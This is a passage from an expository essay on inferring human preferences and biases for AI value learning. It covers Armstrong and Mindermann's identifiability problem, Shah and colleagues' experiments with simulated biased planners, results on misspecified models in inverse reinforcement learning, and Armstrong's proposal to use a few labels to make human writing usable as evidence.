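People nevertheless find the choice between H and H′ easy, and few would take R′ seriously. *Humans interpreting humans* attributes this to the similarity of the models that people have of one another. Most of us would agree that a drunk person is worse at carrying out long-term plans, or that someone close to us who tells us an intimate secret probably trusts us, and the people being judged would agree too. Armstrong's explanation is that evolution is economical, so different people use the same kind of mental machinery to assess others, and each person also uses it to assess herself. A buyer therefore tends to see her own mistakes as a stranger would.

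This justifies a second normative assumption, β: if H and G are both human, G's models of H's preferences and rationality are informative about H's preferences and rationality. Under β, an AI can ask people whether the wheel distorts H's judgement and treat the labels they give as evidence. Armstrong doesn't claim that people's answers are always right or that people always agree.

Researchers often build assumptions of this kind into a model without stating them. They choose the scenario and adjust the model until the agent seems human, for example by assuming that an agent is nearly rational when it has few options but not when it has many. Armstrong doesn't object to this as long as they admit that they are applying their own idea of human rationality. He did the same with H, whom he designed to look human.

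People can agree with each other and still be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann note that psychologists have discovered many biases only recently, and that people tend to overlook their own, which suggests that our intuitive grasp of bias is limited. Anchoring is easy to label because the experiment lets us compare buyers who saw different numbers. Each buyer sees only one number, and may well think her price is fair. She would then give the wrong label, whereas someone who had read about the experiment would get it right. *Normative assumptions* describes a related difficulty in correcting for dishonest answers, since a labelled database of lies and half-truths would itself consist of human answers.

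A reader of *Humans interpreting humans* objected that what people consider their goals may only be signals to one another. If someone is angry with you, you both know what the anger means, but a non-human observer could take it for a friend's passing tantrum, a scene from a play or a commitment to kill. The objection doesn't refute β, because people who share the context can still supply a label. But the AI has to work out which other cases the label applies to, and it may not share enough of the context to do so.

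### Whether the assumption carries over to other biases

How far a label extends also depends on whether biases have enough in common. Armstrong argues that they don't in *What are biases, anyway*, a 2021 post that Gorman helped develop. He uses the programming term "type signature", which describes what kind of object something is, such as a number, a list or a function. Biases come in many types, while preferences come in only a few, because they either rank options or give them numbers.

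In the formal model, all biases are ways in which the planner p differs from a perfectly rational one. But this definition depends on already knowing what the person wants. One common definition of preferences, quoted by Armstrong, is what people would choose with complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and full self-control. If we then define shortcomings in information, cognition and self-control as departures from what serves people's preferences, the definitions are circular. So it helps to describe biases separately, and their descriptions differ greatly. Limited reasoning replaces part of the process by which people predict consequences, and noisy choice replaces part of the process by which they select actions. Availability bias gives some known information too much weight. Recommender systems that lead viewers to ever more extreme videos gradually change the preferences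 themselves. Anchoring could be a flaw in how people estimate quantities, or it could have the same form as a preference.

Akrasia, or weakness of will, changes the weights of a person's real preferences, as present bias does for the employee who spends on payday. The employee's modeller passes along everything that matters, so α detects no bias.

In a 2020 post, Armstrong also says that hindsight bias and racial bias seem quite different from anchoring and from each other. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once we know an outcome, that we expected it all along. Suppose that after an election we ask a voter how likely she had thought her candidate was to win. Her modeller passes on only the question about her earlier opinion, but the result influences her answer, much as the wheel influences H's price. Under α, the result would be irrelevant to her reward function, yet she may care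 about it a great deal. The result should not, however, affect her memory of her earlier belief. We could replace α with an assumption that variables the modeller does not pass on should not affect the answer to the question, but someone would have to supply this new assumption, which is about beliefs as well as rewards.

Racial bias is classified correctly under α in some cases but not in others. Suppose an employer offers different salaries to two equally qualified applicants of different races. If race influences her without her modeller passing it on, this correctly counts as a bias under α. If she notices her reaction and lets it affect the offer, but wishes she didn't have it, race counts as a possible preference. *What are biases, anyway* describes prejudices as instinctive reactions that we don't endorse and would rather be rid of, and gives them the same form as preferences. To classify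 this one as a bias, an AI would have to consider what the employer wants her own preferences to be. If she wholeheartedly endorses her prejudice, it isn't a bias in the sense of a departure from what she wants. People who call it a bias mean that it is unfair to the applicant, which needs a separate label.

Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's 2020 post, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. Their beliefs and preferences should be the same in both, so any difference is probably bias. He thought this would help with racial bias, since people often disapprove of discrimination they practise themselves. He expected an AI to still need labels, though perhaps far fewer, and considered the number an empirical question. The method works only where approval is free of the bias or biased in a different way. It would miss the prejudice of the employer who endorses it, because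 she would approve of her own offers. It could also miss hindsight bias, because people judging a past decision usually know how it turned out.

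## Learning a person's biases from tasks whose goals are known

Biases may be so varied that labelling one teaches an AI little about the others. We could label goals instead. In some tasks we know a person's goal, perhaps because we are paying her to achieve it, and her departures from that goal show how she errs. An AI that has learned this can then correct for her errors in tasks where it doesn't know her goal.

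Suppose the employee who saves only when the rent is due plays a game with the same two situations, and the game pays her for saving. If she again saves only when the rent is due, she makes a mistake when it has been paid. An AI that assumes she makes the same mistakes at home can infer that she wants to save at home too. The game supplies the one bit of information missing from her behaviour at home, as long as she wanted the prize.

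Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea on simulated people in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They wanted to avoid guessing which bias a person has. Their example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. The student has underestimated the work, an error known as the planning fallacy. An AI that assumed present bias instead might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so the student can write it again.

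### Two ways to fit a planner

Shah and colleagues used a neural network as the planner. It receives a map and a reward for each square, and returns a policy. Its structure is modelled on value iteration, a standard method for finding the best policy in a small environment. Value iteration gives each square a value and repeatedly updates it to the reward there plus the value of the best square within reach. The network has adjustable weights in place of these fixed rules, so it can also imitate someone who plans badly.

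A training program compares the network's policy with the person's and makes many small changes to reduce the mismatch. It can change only the weights, only the rewards, or both at once.

The known-goals algorithm has two steps:

1. On tasks with known rewards, it adjusts the weights until the network does what the person did.
2. It then freezes the weights and, on the remaining tasks, adjusts the rewards until the same network again does what the person did.

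The near-rational algorithm doesn't need any known goals:

1. It invents tasks with random rewards and calculates the best policy for each.
2. It trains the network to reproduce these policies, so that the network starts out as a nearly perfect planner.
3. With the weights fixed, it looks for the rewards that best explain the person's real behaviour.
4. Starting from these weights and rewards, it adjusts both together.

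Both algorithms assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. Shah said in an interview on Daniel Filan's podcast that he couldn't define this formally, because a planner that does something different in every environment is still a single planner. In practice, he used one network for all tasks and relied on neural networks' tendency to learn simple functions. However, Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of tasks, so the employee's errors in a game might be of little use for predicting her errors on payday.

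Planning consistently is also compatible with consistently choosing the worst option under the opposite reward function, so each algorithm needs a normative assumption. The known-goals algorithm assumes that the rewards given for some tasks are what the person really wants. The near-rational algorithm assumes that people come close to getting what they want. It applies this assumption only through its starting point, so Filan pointed out that the assumption's strength depends on details such as how long training runs. Shah agreed that a penalty for moving away from the rational planner would probably have been better.

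Researchers who want to know a real person's goal could pay her in lottery tickets, as Filan suggested. A second £1,000 may be worth less to her than the first, but a second ticket doubles her chance of winning, so in standard decision theory two tickets are worth twice as much as one. If she treats the second ticket as worth less, the researchers would have to count this as an error, which is another normative assumption. She may also care less about the tickets than about finishing early.

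### Twelve simulated people

The tests took place on random maps of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward, either positive or negative. Moves sometimes failed and sent the simulated person sideways. There were six kinds of people:

- One planned perfectly.
- Two discounted the future hyperbolically, which is a more gradual form of present bias. The naive one did not foresee temptation and stopped at a small reward on the way to a larger one. The sophisticated one foresaw it and took a longer, more dangerous route to avoid it.
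- A myopic one could see only nearby rewards.
- An overconfident one underestimated the risk of slipping and walked close to danger, while an underconfident one made long detours.

Adding the random errors of noisy rationality to each kind gave six noisy people as well, which made twelve in total.

For each person, the known-goals algorithm received 7,000 policies with their rewards and had to infer the rewards behind another 1,000. The near-rational algorithm received 8,000 policies without rewards and trained beforehand on 7,000 policies of a perfect planner. For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same network to imitate either a perfect or a noisily rational planner and used it unchanged for everyone. They scored each method by how much true reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. These are the averages:

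| Method | Six people without noise | Six noisy people | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes perfect choice | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network, assumes noisy rationality | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network, known goals | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network, near-rational start | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Same, without the near-rational start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact planner, assumes near-perfect choice | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

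On average, both learning algorithms did better than the two fixed assumptions. But the near-rational algorithm barely did better than a fixed assumption that was right about the noise, so it may have learned mainly how noisy each person was. The noisy hyperbolic discounters provide the best evidence that a network can learn a systematic bias. On them, the known-goals algorithm scored 98.5% and 98.8%, while the assumption of noisy rationality scored 77.3% and 74.5%. But on the overconfident people, the known-goals algorithm did worse than one of the fixed assumptions, scoring 82.1% to its 87.5% without noise and 79.2% to its 84.1% with noise.

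Shah told Filan that he had expected known goals to help much more. Shah and colleagues think the near-rational algorithm did about as well as the known-goals algorithm because it started from an assumption that was correct for most of the simulated people and that the known-goals algorithm did not use. Programmers could use both assumptions together.

The version without the near-rational start inferred almost useless rewards, but it was the best of all at predicting what people would do when the walls moved and the rewards stayed the same. It predicted 72.4% of the perfect planner's actions correctly, compared with 63.6% for the version with the near-rational start. Its weights and rewards fitted the behaviour when used together, but the rewards were no use to any other planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem describes this problem.

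The network also planned poorly compared with exact calculation. For the person who planned perfectly, an exact planner scored 98.1%, the known-goals algorithm 86.9% and the near-rational algorithm 88.5%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from imperfect planning is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. This holds for the people without noise, for whom the exact planner did best even when they were biased, but not for the noisy people. The exact planner scored below 9% for two of the noisy people, and its overall average was lower than that of either learning algorithm.

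The maps may also have made bias look less harmful than it is. If a biased person eventually reaches the best square, an observer who assumes the person chooses perfectly can still identify that square, and a perfect planner can then find its own way there. Present bias can do more harm in the employee's case, because it determines whether she saves at all.

### Biases written by hand

Shah and colleagues gave their algorithms 8,000 policies per person. The model of Evans and colleagues inferred a preference for the vegetarian cafe from only three trips to restaurants, because the researchers had written hyperbolic discounting into it. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures the person's impatience. Like present bias, hyperbolic discounting can reverse a person's plans. With k = 1 and a step of one day, she prefers $110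 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days (110/32 = 3.44 against 100/31 = 3.23), but she prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow (100 against 110/2 = 55).

The model calculates how probable each combination of preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise is, given what a person did. Each combination also specifies whether the person foresees their own temptation. In one case, a character takes a long route to the cafe, past a noodle shop that is closed. He may be avoiding the donut store on the direct route, or he may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain the detour, and their three highest-scoring kinds of explanation were the same as the model's.

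Evans and colleagues had no true preferences to check against, so they compared the model with human judges. This is reasonable under Armstrong's assumption that people's models of one another are informative, but a bias that the judges overlooked would not have shown up as an error. Shah and colleagues knew the true rewards because they had simulated the people. They recommend a compromise between the two approaches, in which programmers build in what psychologists know about biases and the system learns the rest.

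### What a wrong model of bias costs

Any model of a person's biases will be partly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. So it matters whether the preferences inferred with a nearly correct model of bias are themselves nearly correct.

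Sometimes it does. Suppose that saving means giving up 4 units now for b units later, and that the employee gives later rewards half their weight. She saves on half of all paydays, which under noisy rationality means saving and spending look equally good to her at the time. Then b/2 = 4, so b = 8, and saving is well worth it. An AI that assumed a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5 would infer b = 6.7, which is close enough to give her the right help. An AI that assumed she had no present bias would infer b = 4 and conclude that she is equally well off saving or spending.

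Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved a general version of this:

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) · D

θ* stands for the numbers that describe the true reward function, such as b in the example, and θ̃ for the inferred ones. The left-hand side is the expected squared error. D measures how far the assumed model's predictions are from the person's actual choices, and c measures how sharply the fit to those choices worsens as θ moves away from its best value. The bound holds only if the fit has a single peak of this kind. Roughly, this means that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make her switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues think this is usually true, although they give a simple navigation problem in which it isn't.

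They proved that, without this condition, an arbitrarily small mistake in the model can lead to a very large error in the inferred rewards. But their proof relies on a person who departs from the model in exactly the actions that were recorded, which they consider unlikely in practice.

Hong and colleagues also studied ten people playing Lunar Lander, a computer game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then tried to infer the pad's position from the policy's behaviour, using models that ranged from near-perfect play to the imitation policy itself. The estimate improved as the model got closer to the imitation policy, and small errors in the model never ruined it. This is encouraging, but the test combined all ten players into one policy and involved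 inferring only one number.

With a correct model of a person's bias, an observer can even learn what she values from her errors. In an example from Chan, Critch and Dragan's *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whatever the rewards are, so her behaviour doesn't show which reward is larger. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

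The outlook is worse if the reward function can take any form. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows which mistakes the usual models tolerate. Noisy rationality with the wrong β still ranks all policies correctly. It also identifies the best policy whenever the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation. So if the employee wants to save, the inference is safe as long as she lapses on fewer than half of her paydays. The assumption of perfect choice tolerates no mistakes.

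These results require the AI to know how much the person discounts the future. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee nearly correct preferences, however small the error. The same is true of small errors about how likely an action is to lead to each outcome. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would be enough.

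For example, suppose that spending is worth 1 to the employee and saving 0, and that her discount factor is 0.99, meaning next month's rewards count for 0.99 as much as this month's. An AI that assumes a factor of 0.98 could infer that spending is worth 1, while saving gives her −9,800 now and 10,000 next month. At 0.98 the two amounts cancel, so this reward function predicts her behaviour perfectly. At 0.99, however, saving is worth 9,900 − 9,800 = 100. If the AI later learned the right factor but kept the inferred rewards, it would push her to save, although she prefers to spend. Even if the assumed factor were closer to the real one, larger inferred rewards would produce the same error.

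Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that only one reward function fits the data best. They also object to measuring error by numerical distance, since two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank every policy in opposite orders. But Skalse and Abate's own results concern what an algorithm can guarantee, not how often it goes wrong. Few people would believe that the employee's savings involve two huge amounts that almost cancel. Skalse and Abate accept that excluding such reward functions might restore the guarantee, as long as the true one isn't excluded too.

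Deciding what to exclude requires another normative assumption. Shah and Filan discussed someone who eats cake but wears a seatbelt. If an AI assumes that she chooses perfectly, it could infer that she minds dying in a car accident but doesn't mind dying from the effects of eating cake. Most of us would exclude this inference because we assume that she values her life about the same whatever threatens it. Filan added that she might like cake and still want a long life.

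By the time of the interview, Shah no longer expected his method to matter much for advanced AI. He still thought AI systems would need to infer what people want, but he expected watching people's behaviour to be a small part of this. He suggested that an AI that had to design a city would read books on urban planning, ask the future residents what they would like, and check its plans with whoever had given it the task.

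## The proposal that a few labels can make human writing usable as evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to an AI that reads books instead of watching people, because writing is behaviour too. The employee's policy π already includes every diary entry she would write, so reading her diary can't rule out any explanation that fits π. In August 2020, Armstrong proposed a way round this that might need only a little labelling.

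### Labels first, then texts

The proposal starts from a person h with policy π_h, and a small set of labelled data, D. Armstrong gives three examples of what D could contain: that anchoring, as shown in a particular scenario, is a bias; that people are at least weakly rational; and that they often don't think of courses of action they have never seen. The algorithm would then work roughly as follows:

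1. From D, it forms three provisional categories, written preferences\*, beliefs\* and biases\*. The asterisks mark them as the algorithm's own generalisations, which may or may not match what we mean by the words.
2. It uses these categories to interpret D′, which is human writing such as psychology papers, Wikipedia and fiction. A sentence about what people want can now count as information about what they want, and the algorithm learns to recognise lies, metaphors and exaggerations.
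3. Using D, D′ and π_h together, it looks for quantities in π_h that belong to only one category, and so isolates what h wants.

The third step needs this preparation because the patterns that are easiest to find in behaviour are usually mixtures. A latent variable is a quantity that nobody measures directly but that we can calculate simply from the policy. Armstrong infers from the theorem that such variables will typically combine preferences, beliefs and biases. One way to find them is principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of columns in a large table of data that account for most of the variation. In the records of thousands of savers, it might find a variable we could call thrift. But thrift would combine how much people care about their old age, what they believe about interest and how well they resist temptation. A low score therefore wouldn't show whether someone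 needed a commitment device, an explanation of interest or no help.

Armstrong hopes that D, which looks too small because separating preferences from the rest may take a great deal of information, will work as a key to the much larger amount of information in D′. For example, suppose 1,000 people each write either "I want to save" or "I want to spend", and the AI thinks it equally likely that they all write what they want or that they all write the opposite. If each person is equally likely to want either, the AI initially lacks 1,000 bits of information, one per writer. After reading everything, it lacks only one bit, which is whether the writers mean what they wrote or the opposite, but it still can't say what any particular writer wants. A label for a single writer then reveals what all 1,000 want.

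A few labels are enough only if writers share conventions that apply across subjects. If people followed a separate convention for each of 20 subjects, the AI would need 20 labels, and if each writer had her own convention, the AI could learn nothing about anyone else from a label. Armstrong later suggested that an AI that already understands human concepts might need only an instruction to take a collection of psychology research as roughly true.

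### Sentences as acts

Without D, the text adds little. Armstrong points out that one of the simplest explanations of D′ and π_h together is that h is always rational and that D′ consists of "speech acts". By this he means sentences that people produce for their effect, like a dishonest politician's speech, which we shouldn't take as correct information. (Philosophers use the term more broadly, and include sincere statements.)

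When a psychologist writes that people irrationally put off saving, we normally read this as testimony about other people. But she could also be a perfectly rational person who wanted to see that sentence in a journal, in which case it is not evidence about saving. An AI can predict her paper equally well under either reading. Even an AI that knew every human's policy, meaning how they would act in any situation, could still treat everyone as rational and every sentence as something its writer wanted to write rather than as testimony.

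This reading seems absurd to us because thousands of psychologists, novelists and diarists have no obvious reason to pretend that people make mistakes. That objection assumes that people need a reason to pretend and usually say what they think when they have nothing to gain. An AI without these assumptions could model each author as finding it rewarding to write exactly what she writes. The argument proves only that the reading fits the text. Experiments are needed to find out whether a trained language model would adopt anything like it.

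### What a reader brings to Herodotus

To show how much we rely on such assumptions, Armstrong uses a claim attributed to the Greek historian Herodotus that civil strife is worse than a common war effort by as much as war is worse than peace. Taken literally, this would be ideal data for a reward function, because it gives the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. If peace is worth 1 and a common war 0, then civil strife is worth −1. An AI that adopted these numbers would be indifferent between a common war and a coin toss between peace and civil strife.

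A sensible reader would not read the line this way. Armstrong says we would first want to know whether the quotation is genuine, who Herodotus was, whether his experience is relevant, and how warfare and people's preferences have changed since his time.

The original passage in Herodotus's *Histories* (1920 translation) answers some of these questions. There had been talk of giving the Athenians command of the Greek fleet, but the allies resisted, and the Athenians waived their claim because a quarrel over the leadership would have destroyed Greece. Herodotus approves of their decision and gives the comparison as his reason. Another translation has "disagreement between those of the same race" instead of civil strife, so he has quarrels among Greeks in mind, and the line is weak evidence about riots or revolutions elsewhere.

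The next sentence adds that the Athenians gave way only for as long as they urgently needed the allies, as their later conduct proved. Someone who had seen only the concession might have concluded that they didn't care about the command. The text corrects this mistaken inference from behaviour, as D′ is supposed to do. But it does so only for a reader who understands that people can want something and give it up for a while, and who can judge whether Herodotus was fair to the Athenians.

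### Why more reading or more intelligence may not help

Psychologists write for other people, so their papers can be clear to human readers and still rely on assumptions that no paper states. An AI therefore needs some concept of preference before it can learn about preferences from texts. Armstrong calls this a chicken-and-egg problem.

The circularity need not be a problem if the AI starts with roughly the right categories. Suppose 101 passages each give independent evidence about whether putting off saving is a bias, and the AI goes with the majority. If its categories lead it to interpret each passage correctly with a probability of 0.6, it will reach the right verdict about 98% of the time. If the probability is 0.4, it will be wrong about 98% of the time. Reading more passages makes the right verdict more likely if the probability is above 0.5 and less likely if it is below. Real authors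 copy one another, so their passages aren't independent, and the effect would be weaker but in the same direction.

In a later thought experiment, Armstrong describes an alien whose species is sincere mainly in public and under strong emotion. She wrongly assumes that humans are the same, and she finds plenty of evidence for this. For example, people who praise the powerful in public and mock them in private also tend to obey them, so their conduct matches the praise. If we calmly explain her mistake in private, she ignores the content and agrees with us out of politeness. If we shout the explanation in public, she notices that we are faking the emotion and revises her theory to exclude such performances.

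A reader objected that we have to give an AI labelled examples anyway, and that these would presumably tell it which statements to trust. A label would solve the alien's problem if she accepted it as true, but if she treated it as just another human statement, she would reinterpret it like the rest. The programmers therefore have to build D into the training procedure as a standard of correctness, rather than just add it to the texts.

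Armstrong argues that a lack of intelligence doesn't cause these problems. His example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that would need infinite computing power and is often used as a model of perfect intelligence. Even AIXI would fail to classify images if it had incorrect labels or too few examples to settle the ambiguous cases.

Intelligence can reduce the number of labels a system needs. If pictures of cats and pictures of dogs form two clearly separate groups, a clever enough system can find the groups by itself and needs only one label for each. How much intelligence helps here therefore depends on whether preferences, beliefs and biases also form separate groups.

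### The optimistic and pessimistic scenarios

In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labels are enough for the algorithm's categories to correspond closely to ours, and it can then learn the details from human writing. In the pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate.

One reason for pessimism is that the brain often reuses its parts. The moral preference for purity reuses part of the emotion of disgust, and Armstrong thinks that individual biases and preferences probably share mechanisms too. Anchoring could then have more in common with a taste for nuts than with the illusion of control, the tendency to overestimate one's influence on events. "Bias" might be a category like "weed", whose members have little in common except that gardeners don't want them. A botanist who knew everything about plants but nothing about gardeners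 couldn't identify the other weeds from three examples.

In this scenario, the categories would fit the labelled cases but go wrong elsewhere. Programmers could correct a mistake by adding examples, but the algorithm would make large errors again as soon as it reached an area without labels. The algorithm would also be hard to check, because people often have trouble telling preferences, beliefs and biases apart.

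People can interpret one another approximately, which seems to support the optimistic scenario. Tasks that are easy for humans can be hard to program (Moravec's paradox), and a smarter algorithm would solve that problem, but Armstrong replies that this task may be badly defined, in which case no algorithm is smart enough. He imagines that the brain contains a "Human Agency Interpreter", which interprets other people largely by empathy, projecting our own preferences and beliefs onto them. In the optimistic scenario, a few examples and the Wikipedia page on theory of mind would let the algorithm extract a reasonable copy of this interpreter and use it on everyone. In the pessimistic scenario, the interpreter is entangled with the rest of the brain, and we would need a theory of mind to find it.

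The same division therefore recurs one level up. Discussing the two scenarios, Armstrong mentions an informal result that if any one of these things is easy to deduce, whether preferences or the human theory of mind, so are the others.

Experiments could distinguish between the two scenarios. Researchers could label cases of anchoring and present bias, for example, and then test a system on hindsight bias and prejudice. Adding labels should reduce errors on the unlabelled biases in the optimistic scenario, but only on the labelled ones in the pessimistic scenario. To find out whether labels make human writing usable as evidence, researchers could give the same labels to two systems, only one of them trained on psychology papers and novels, and compare how much each improves. These tests would have to use cases on which people largely agree, because otherwise a low score might only reflect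 disagreement about the right answer.

### Comparing what people do with what they approve of

Sammy Martin responded to this proposal by suggesting a comparison between what people do and what they approve of. One of his examples is that people discount the future more heavily in what they do than in what they say they want.

The employee with present bias spends on payday, but if someone had asked her a month earlier to approve of saving on that day, she would have said yes. If what she wants hasn't changed, comparing the two responses shows that at least one of them doesn't reflect it, but not which one. Perhaps she wants to save and gives in to temptation, or perhaps she wants to spend and approves of saving because it sounds responsible. Her approval is part of her policy too, so the theorem applies to both responses together.

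A normative assumption that approval is closer to what people want would settle the matter, and this one label might do so for many decisions at once. But the assumption isn't safe everywhere, because people can usually approve of something without giving anything up, just as they can name a price in a survey without paying it.

Martin proposed a first experiment using existing methods. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an AI infers from a person's actions what she wants and tries to help her get it, so it should learn her revealed preferences. A system that learns from people's judgements of its behaviour should learn their stated preferences. Researchers could train both and see how often they learn different policies. Martin knew of work that combined several sources to estimate a reward function more accurately, but not of any that used disagreements between actions and approval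 to find biases. He thought the method should help somewhat even in the pessimistic scenario, unless people's preferences and beliefs vary more between acting and approving than their biases do.

Human writing would be a rich source of evidence about what people approve of, because novels, obituaries and advice columns are full of judgements on what other people did. However, the AI would first have to recognise approval, and an obituary writer who calls a miser "careful with money" may not mean it as approval.

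### Three kinds of access to a mind

Steven Byrnes, another commenter, asked whether a perfect model of the brain would solve the problem. He guessed that the answer would be no, unless we also had a function that takes a snapshot of the brain and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. In his next post, Armstrong distinguished three kinds of access to an agent:

| Access | What it reveals | Example |
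|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The policy, meaning what the agent would do in any situation | The employee saves when the rent is due and spends otherwise |
| White-box | The algorithm, meaning the internal parts and how they interact | When the rent is due, one group of neurons excites another, and she saves |
| Structured white-box | What the parts do or mean | The first group represents her fear of losing her home |

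People have a mixture of the first and third kinds of access to one another. We observe what others do and use our theory of mind to infer, for instance, that someone who freezes on stage is probably frightened.

Even complete knowledge of a system's behaviour doesn't determine its algorithm, because many algorithms produce the same behaviour. Engineers who model an unknown system choose among them according to their purpose. A straight line through the data is often good enough, but not for calibrating a sensitive particle detector. Simplicity also works well as a criterion when inferring an algorithm from behaviour.

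A diagram that divides a person into beliefs, preferences and an action selector doesn't settle what those parts mean. We can swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences", or give a part an arbitrary name such as "tuna", without changing the diagram. We can also draw the boundaries differently, so that the beliefs and preferences only pass information along and the action selector does all the processing. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner, and it is simpler than a sensible division because it doesn't require specifying where each part ends.

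To exclude such interpretations, Armstrong uses structural assumptions, which are normative assumptions extended to cover beliefs and other features of the mind. A very weak assumption is that beliefs and preferences respond to new information and influence the choice of action. This excludes the tuna but still allows us to swap beliefs and preferences. A stronger assumption is that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. The employee's estimate of her bank balance may change every day, while her wish for a secure old age hardly changes in ten years. Armstrong would add that sudden changes in a person's preferences tend to accompany major crises. He hopes that enough assumptions of this kind will make the concept of a preference so rich that only something clearly a preference can fit it.

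The assumption that preferences change more slowly than beliefs helps less than it seems to. People's desire to eat comes and goes within hours, faster than most of their beliefs change. Armstrong notes that we could call this either a preference that depends on hunger or a constant preference for eating when hungry. The second description preserves the rule, but if we allow it, we must also allow R_π, the reward function that gives 1 to whatever the employee does in each situation, because it never changes either. The rule may help an AI tell her preferences from her beliefs, but R and −R always change at the same speed, so it can't show whether she wants to save or to avoid saving. To learn that, the AI will need a different kind of label, such as one stating that people's regret is usually sincere.

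### Whether preferences are part of the brain

Byrnes also asked what would happen if none of the parts corresponded to preferences. A model of the brain might contain quantities a, b, c and d, with

preferences = f(a, b, c, d, …)

where f isn't part of the brain's algorithm and only onlookers calculate it. Inflation is similar. It depends on thousands of prices, but no shop sets it, and statisticians have to decide which prices to include.

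Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way people interpret robots and each other, but thought they might still prove to be a natural abstraction once people put some effort into defining them. If Byrnes is right, even a perfect scan of the employee's brain wouldn't show her preferences as a separate part, and an AI would have to learn f from the onlookers. Human writing would then matter more to the proposal, because it records many of the onlookers' conclusions, for instance when a novelist describes someone who wants one thing and does another.

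Armstrong's 2019 research agenda, which the labelling proposal could help carry out, has two parts: identifying preferences in people's mental models, and combining them into a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he explains that he started with mental models because behaviour can't reveal preferences. When someone imagines going to the cinema and thinks it would be better to take a friend, the comparison is a partial preference, since it leaves out nearly everything else in the world. Armstrong considers identifying these preferences the more important part, and labels and human writing would be useful for it. Charlie Steiner was sympathetic to the agenda but thought that too much of it was specified by hand. Image recognition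 had advanced when researchers replaced hand-designed features with larger models and more computing power, and he suspected that value learning would advance the same way. The 2020 proposal partly meets this criticism, because the algorithm forms its own categories.

Steiner also doubted that an AI could acquire our concepts just by learning to predict the world and what people write about it. He argued that, with enough resources, it would describe people in more detail than they describe themselves. Someone who wants to stay healthy, for example, isn't thinking about the state of each organ. Acting on the AI's description of her may lead to the same choices today as acting on her own, but the choices could differ if technology let her replace her organs with machines.

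A reader replied that human brains also encode concepts differently, yet travellers learn the values of foreigners reasonably well. Steiner accepted this for everyday cases, but said that people who agree on those can disagree widely on unfamiliar ones. The reader proposed that the AI find cases where its possible interpretations differ and ask people about them. Choosing labels this way could greatly reduce the number needed. But Steiner doubted that people's answers would be reliable on the hardest questions, where the AI would most need their help.

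## Psychology papers as evidence of what is a bias

Psychologists have written at length about human error, so their papers are an obvious source of normative assumptions for an AI. In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong suggests that programmers could tell an AI that already understands human concepts to look through a collection of psychology research and "take it as roughly true", and that this single instruction might give it every assumption it needs. Since humans already understand these concepts, a commenter asked whether a person who followed the instruction would arrive at the right assumptions. The reply was that they would not, but that they would get much closer than other approaches do, and that someone might refine the method until it was correct.

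### What an experiment adds to behaviour

If shoppers pay more for chocolates with a high price on the box, this is poor evidence of bias, because a high price often indicates quality. An experimenter can rule out this explanation by choosing the number at random.

*The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) describes a classic version of the experiment with social security numbers, which Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec published in 2003. Fifty-five MBA students named the most they would pay for each of six products, including a cordless keyboard, two wines and Belgian chocolates. The top fifth of students by their social security digits named prices between 2.16 and 3.46 times as high as the bottom fifth did.

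The students also had a reason to answer truthfully. If a student's stated maximum was chosen to count, the experimenters drew a random price, and she bought the product at that price if it was below her maximum. Suppose the chocolates are worth $15 to her. Her best answer is then $15. If she writes $25 and the experimenters draw $20, she pays $5 more than the chocolates are worth to her. If she writes $10 and they draw $12, she misses a purchase that would have left her $3 better off.

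A person's digits have nothing to do with how much she likes chocolate, so the students with high digits should have liked it about as much, on average, as the others. The difference in price must therefore come from the number. This is a causal finding, and an AI that knew everyone's policy π would already know it. Calling the effect a bias requires the further claim that such numbers "should have no bearing" on what people will pay, which the experiment does not test. That claim applies a norm of rationality, under which the price a person will pay may depend on the product and her circumstances but not on an unrelated number. The norm rules out any reward function that gives her satisfaction for naming a number close to her digits, which the bids alone could not do.

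A real AI doesn't know π, so it can learn from the data too. Across the experiments that Yoon and colleagues analysed together, each extra dollar in the number participants saw raised the price by about 23 cents. If a buyer offers $40 after seeing the number 80, the AI can estimate that she would have offered about $26 after seeing 20, since 40 − 60 × 0.23 = 26.20. But every participant saw a number, so the AI can't calculate from these experiments what she would have offered without one.

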